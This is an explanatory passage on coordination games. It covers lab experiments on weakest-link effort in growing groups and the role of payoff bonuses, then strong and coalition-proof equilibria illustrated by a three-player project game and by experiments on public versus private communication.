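After surveying the experiments, Devetag and Ortmann concluded that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", both in the laboratory and outside it. The groups in the 1990 experiment faced unusually hard conditions: many strangers, no communication, and a reward only twice the cost of effort. But coordination fails very reliably under those conditions, and Weber notes that even letting a large group communicate doesn't make coordination easy.

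Large firms often need everyone to do their part, and many manage it, yet no large group in the earlier experiments had settled on the best equilibrium. To explain this difference, Weber suggested that successful large groups start small. Two founders can easily reach a high effort, and newcomers who know this can expect the others to continue.

Groups of 12 students played with the 1990 payoffs, each reduced by 40 cents. Five control groups had 12 members from the start, and the minimum fell to 1 in all of them. In nine other sessions, two people played for the first five or six rounds while the rest watched. The others then joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In eight of these sessions the founding pair reached a minimum of 7, and in the ninth it reached 6.

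In the first round with all 12 members, the minimum was still 7 in three sessions. It was 5, 4 and 3 in three others and had fallen to 1 in the remaining three. Slow growth therefore helped, but not reliably. If each of the ten newcomers had a 90% chance of keeping the group at 7, we would expect about one group in three to reach full size at 7, and three of the nine did. Across all the growing groups, 24 of the 34 falls in the minimum came in a round when the group grew. In two of the three groups that reached full size at 7, the minimum also fell at the very end, when few rounds remained to benefit from keeping it high.

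Starting small is not enough if newcomers don't know the group's history, because each arrival then brings back the original uncertainty. In three further sessions, newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier rounds. The minimum fell to 1 in all three sessions by the time the group had eight members, and in each session at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 when they first played.

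The number of sessions is small. When each session counts as one observation, the difference between the control groups and the groups with informed newcomers is only weakly significant (p-value of about 0.1, one-tailed test). The result is still striking because no control group ever had a minimum above 4.

Growth can also lead members to expect less effort from each other. In one session they came to expect the minimum to drop by one whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their effort in advance. In another experiment that Weber describes, four subjects acted as managers and decided when to add people to their groups. All four expanded too quickly at first and saw the minimum fall. Two of them started again, added people more slowly, and ended with groups of 12 at minimums of 6 and 7.

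### Changing the payoffs for a while

Slow growth doesn't help a large group that is already stuck. A temporary bonus might, because it can make high effort worth trying, and the best equilibrium remains an equilibrium after the bonus ends. In a group of four with the 1990 payoffs, the potential is highest when everyone chooses effort 1, but raising the reward for each unit of the minimum from 20 to 50 cents would move the peak to effort 7. If the group then reached 7, a member who cut effort alone would still lose money after the reward returned to 20 cents.

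The free-effort rounds in the 1990 experiment were a temporary subsidy of this kind, and they had no lasting benefit. One reason may be that not quite everyone chose 7. If each of 15 people chooses 7 with probability 96%, at least one chooses less 46% of the time, so a group could play all these rounds without becoming confident that the minimum would be 7. Players also learn little about what others will do when effort is costly from seeing them choose 7 when it is free.

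Weber points to a more successful attempt by Jordi Brandts and David Cooper, published in 2006. They let groups of four fall to low effort and then raised the reward for coordinating. Effort improved, and large increases worked no better than small ones. Groups that reached higher effort mostly kept it when the reward fell again. This suggests that the bonus worked partly as a signal to try again together, since its size would otherwise have mattered more. These groups also needed only four people to agree, far fewer than in a group of 15.

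Caring about the other players makes no difference in Hi-Lo, but it can help here. Suppose each player gives weight α to the average payoff of the others and 1 − α to their own. A rise in the minimum is still worth 20 cents, because everyone receives it, but the cost of one's own effort now counts for only (1 − α) × 10 cents. The potential then favours effort 7 if α is above 1 − 2/n. In a group of three, a weight of just over one third is enough. In a group of 15, it would have to exceed about 87%, which is more concern for strangers than most people have. Experimenters have raised effort by giving players a strong sense of belonging to the same group, perhaps partly because it makes them care more about each other's payoffs.

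### Choosing one's partners

None of these experiments let players leave their group. Being able to leave changes the risk, because a player whose group keeps making little effort can look for one that makes more. It also gives players who make little effort a reason to make more, if the others would otherwise leave them.

*Efficient Large-Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports an experiment in which players could leave their group and groups could merge. In most communities, large groups playing the best equilibrium came to prevail. Small groups formed first and established a norm of maximum effort. Their members also learned not to panic when the minimum dipped for a round. Otherwise, a single low choice would start the decline in effort that Van Huyck and colleagues saw. People who had doubted at first eventually adopted the norm, and coordination was even faster after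 the game restarted.

The payoffs in that experiment included economies of scale, so members of a larger group could earn more at the same effort. Without this, players would have had little reason to let a group grow, since each new member could lower the minimum. The result doesn't show that free choice of partners would produce large groups under the 1990 payoffs. Players might well stay in pairs, where perfect coordination would earn them $1.30 each, the same as in a group of 15, and would depend on only one other person.

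## A three-player game: two players can gain by abandoning the best equilibrium

In the weakest-link game, no group can gain by leaving the best equilibrium together, because no other outcome gives any player a higher payoff. But a best equilibrium has to be best only among the pure equilibria. In a game with three or more players, two of them may gain by switching together to an outcome that isn't an equilibrium of the whole game.

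Suppose Cara decides whether to fund a project that Ann and Ben run. If she declines, each player gets 1. If she funds it, Ann and Ben each choose whether to share the profits with her or exclude her, and the project fails unless they make the same choice. The payoffs, listed in the order Ann, Ben, Cara, are from van Damme's survey.

| If Cara funds the project | Ben: share | Ben: exclude |
|---|---|---|
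| **Ann: share** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Ann: exclude** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

Suppose all three choose at the same time. If Cara funds the project and Ann and Ben both share, each player gets 2. Ann or Ben would get 0 by switching alone, and Cara would get 1, so this is a strict equilibrium. If at least one of Ann and Ben excludes Cara, she would get nothing from funding, so she declines. Ann and Ben then get 1 whatever they do, so the three combinations in which Cara declines and one or both of them exclude her are also equilibria.

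The game therefore has four pure equilibria. One gives everyone a payoff of 2 and the others give everyone 1, so the first is best for all three. It is also efficient, because the only outcome that gives anyone more leaves Cara with nothing.

### A private agreement

Suppose the three players meet and agree on the best equilibrium. Ann and Ben could then talk privately and agree to exclude Cara. If she funds the project as planned, they get 3 each instead of 2. Neither has a reason to break this second agreement, because whoever broke it alone would get 0 instead of 3.

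If Cara foresees this, she declines, and everyone gets 1. She would fund the project only if she thought Ann and Ben were at least 50% likely to share. Being able to talk privately therefore makes Ann and Ben worse off. They could promise Cara not to talk privately, but that promise would be no more binding than the first.

Cara may have reason to worry even if Ann and Ben cannot talk. Once she has funded the project, Ann and Ben face a game of Hi-Lo in which "exclude" is High. Payoff dominance selects "share" when applied to all three players, but "exclude" when applied only to Ann and Ben. Van Damme notes that Harsanyi and Selten had already pointed out this kind of conflict.

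This problem can arise only with at least three players. In a two-player game, if both players leave a best equilibrium for another pair of pure strategies that neither would abandon alone, that pair is also a pure equilibrium, so it cannot give either player a higher payoff. With three players, Ann and Ben's new agreement only has to be stable while Cara keeps funding the project, so it need not be an equilibrium of the whole game.

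### Strong equilibrium

Aumann's *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959) introduced strong equilibrium, which takes such joint deviations into account. An equilibrium is strong if no group of players can all become better off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's strategies stay the same. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium when the group is a single player, and it means that no outcome is strictly better for everyone when the group includes all players.

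The project game has no strong equilibrium. Ann and Ben can gain by leaving the best equilibrium together, and all three players can gain by moving from any other pure equilibrium to the best one. No mixed equilibrium is strong either, because Cara also declines in every one of them.

The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium either, since both suspects would gain if they both switched from confessing to silence. But each would then want to confess. Moreno and Wooders (1996) argue in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* that a deviation like this shouldn't count against an agreement, because the players who planned it would not carry it out.

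One remedy is to count a joint deviation only if no member would then want to change strategy alone. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* uses this version, and confessing passes its test. In the project game, however, no pure equilibrium passes, because Ann and Ben's switch to "exclude" counts, and so does a move by all three players from a poor equilibrium to the best one. That second move counts even though Ann and Ben would abandon the best equilibrium as soon as they could talk privately.

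### Coalition-proof equilibrium

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, dealt with this by requiring a deviation to pass the same test as the agreement it replaces. They define a coalition-proof equilibrium one player at a time:

- **One player.** A strategy is coalition-proof if it gives the highest available payoff.
- **Two players.** An agreement is self-enforcing if each player's strategy is coalition-proof when the other's is fixed, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. It is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing agreement gives both players strictly more.
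- **Three players.** An agreement is self-enforcing if, when we fix the strategies of any one or two players, the strategies of the rest are coalition-proof in the game that remains. It is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing agreement gives all three players strictly more.

The definition continues in the same way for larger games.

To test the best equilibrium of the project game, we fix Cara's choice to fund. In the smaller game that remains, Ann and Ben get 2 each from sharing and 3 each from excluding. Both are equilibria of this game, but excluding is better for both players, so sharing is not coalition-proof there. The best equilibrium of the whole game is therefore not self-enforcing.

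Now take the equilibrium in which Cara declines and both others would exclude her. If we fix Cara's choice, Ann and Ben get 1 whatever they do, so they cannot gain. If we fix Ben's choice, Ann and Cara cannot both gain, because Cara cannot get more than 1 when Ben excludes her. The same is true of Ben and Cara if we fix Ann's choice, so the agreement is self-enforcing.

The other two equilibria fail. If Ann would share and Ben would exclude, Ben and Cara can switch together to "share" and "fund". This raises their payoffs from 1 to 2, and neither then has a reason to switch back.

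So the only coalition-proof pure equilibrium is the one in which Cara declines and both of the others would exclude her. It gives each player half as much as the best equilibrium. All three would like to move to the best equilibrium, but the poor one is still coalition-proof because an agreement to play the best one is not self-enforcing.

### When these equilibria exist

The stag equilibrium in Aumann's game is strong, and it remains strong after any small change in the payoffs. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) calls it well known that a strong equilibrium "almost never exists", which is misleading for pure equilibria. The claim is true of equilibria in which players randomize, since *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) shows that only a "small" set of games has a strong equilibrium of this kind.

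A direct count of the 576 two-by-two tables without ties shows that 476 have a pure equilibrium for which no other cell is better for both players. Another 72 have no pure equilibrium. The remaining 28, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, have a single pure equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other cell.

Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, as *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) notes, but a coalition-proof equilibrium need not be strong. Every finite two-player game has a coalition-proof equilibrium, because it has a Nash equilibrium for which no other Nash equilibrium is strictly better for both players. A three-player game may have no coalition-proof equilibrium.

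*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) gives an example adapted from Bernheim and colleagues. To divide five coins, three players each vote for a ranking of the three. If at least two vote for the same ranking, the player ranked first gets 3 coins, the second gets 2 and the third gets none. If all three votes differ, nobody gets anything.

Under any agreement, even one that uses a lottery, the players' expected payoffs add up to at most 5. The lowest expected payoff is therefore at most 5/3, and the next lowest is at most 5/2. The two players with these payoffs can both gain by voting together for a ranking that gives them 2 and 3, respectively. The paper proves that their deviation is self-enforcing, so no agreement among the three is coalition-proof.

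Moreno and Wooders give a condition that guarantees a coalition-proof equilibrium. We first repeatedly remove any strategy that is worse than another whatever the other players do. If one of the remaining outcomes gives every player at least as much as all the others, it is coalition-proof. Hunting stag together passes this test, and so does maximum effort in the weakest-link game. The best equilibrium of the project game fails because Ann and Ben prefer another remaining outcome, which counts in the comparison even though it isn't an equilibrium.

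### Agreements that use a secret coin toss

Bernheim and colleagues' definition assumes that players choose independently. Moreno and Wooders argue that players who can talk can also coordinate their random choices, as in a correlated equilibrium. They illustrate this with a three-player version of matching pennies. If all three coins show the same face, Ann and Ben win 1 each and Cara loses 2. Otherwise, Ann and Ben lose 1 each and Cara wins 2.

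In one pure equilibrium, Ann and Ben show heads and Cara shows tails. In the other, Ann and Ben show tails and Cara shows heads. Each player gets the same payoff in both, so each counts as a best equilibrium. But Ann and Ben can leave either one by both turning over their coins, which raises their payoffs from −1 to 1 each. In the only mixed equilibrium, all three choose at random, and Ann and Ben get an average of −1/2 each. They could raise this to 0 by both showing heads. The game therefore has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium.

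It does have a coalition-proof agreement if Ann and Ben can toss a coin that Cara doesn't see. They both show heads or both show tails, with equal probability, and Cara chooses at random. Everyone then gets 0 on average, and no player or group can do better. In the project game, however, correlation doesn't make the best equilibrium coalition-proof, because Ann and Ben do best by agreeing to exclude Cara whenever there is any chance that she will fund the project.

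In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, Moreno and Wooders (1998) tested the matching game with real payments. Groups of three exchanged typed messages for 15 minutes, publicly and in private pairs, and then played once. The two allies chose the same option in 59 of 69 groups, or 86%, compared with 50% if they had chosen independently and at random. They won in 31 groups, or 45%, which is not significantly different from the one half that the coalition-proof agreement predicts but well above the one quarter in the mixed equilibrium. Since the agreement implies that allies always match, it fits the results only if we allow for errors.

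### Should joint deviations count?

Van Damme agrees with Nash's suggestion that a theory of independent choice should not include deviations by groups. If players can talk, the game should include their messages as moves that each player chooses individually. We can then look for an ordinary equilibrium of the larger game. But Van Damme accepts that coalition-proofness can be a useful shortcut.

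Bernheim and colleagues consider players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. If talking lets the three players in the project game reach the best equilibrium, it presumably also lets Ann and Ben agree to leave it. This undermines the argument that players who can talk will always agree on the best equilibrium, though it doesn't show that joint deviations matter in every game.

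Ann and Ben gain only if Cara does not hear their new plan. If they had to announce it in front of her, she would decline and they would get 1 each instead of 2, so they would have no reason to announce it. *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* (Jamison, 2012) models public conversations of this kind. In one of its examples, two players could gain 1 each by leaving an efficient equilibrium, but the third player's response would leave them 1 worse off than before. The equilibrium is not coalition-proof, but it is the one that public conversation leads to in the model.

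Other critics also think that coalition-proofness accounts for too few later deviations. *Negotiation-proof Nash equilibrium* calls it myopic, and *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* objects that it considers further deviations only within the group that deviated first. In the coin-division game, for example, the player left with nothing could offer first place to whichever of the other two is getting 2. Neither criticism gives Ann and Ben a reason to keep to the best equilibrium of the project game if they can talk in secret. Cara cannot respond to a plan she doesn't know about, and she has nothing to offer them, because 3 is already the most they can get.

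### Public and private promises

In *Whom are you talking with?*, Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues (2014) tested whether it matters who hears the conversation between players. In their game, each of three players chooses X or Y. If all choose X, each gets 8, and if all choose Y, each gets 4. These are the two pure equilibria. If exactly two choose Y, they get 16 each and the third gets nothing. If only one chooses Y, nobody gets anything. Any two players can therefore double their payoffs from the best equilibrium, where all choose X, by switching to Y together.

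In Berlin, 210 subjects played eight rounds in changing groups. Some could not communicate, while others exchanged messages about their intentions before each choice, publicly, privately with each partner, or both.

With public messages only, groups reached the best equilibrium more than half the time, and 63% of the time in the final rounds. In the other three conditions they almost never reached it, and by the final rounds more than 80% of groups were at the worse equilibrium.

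Subjects who could send private messages often used them to arrange the deviation that the theory predicts. When they could send both public and private messages, they most often announced X publicly, repeated it to one partner and told the other Y. But subjects were more trusting than the theory assumes. Even in the final rounds, more than a third of those who had heard only promises to choose X chose X.

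Groups that could not communicate also ended up at the worse equilibrium, so private messages did not destroy cooperation that would otherwise have lasted. The best equilibrium was risky even without secret agreements, because choosing X was worthwhile only if a player thought each of the others was at least 80% likely to choose it. Promises could overcome that risk only if they were public.
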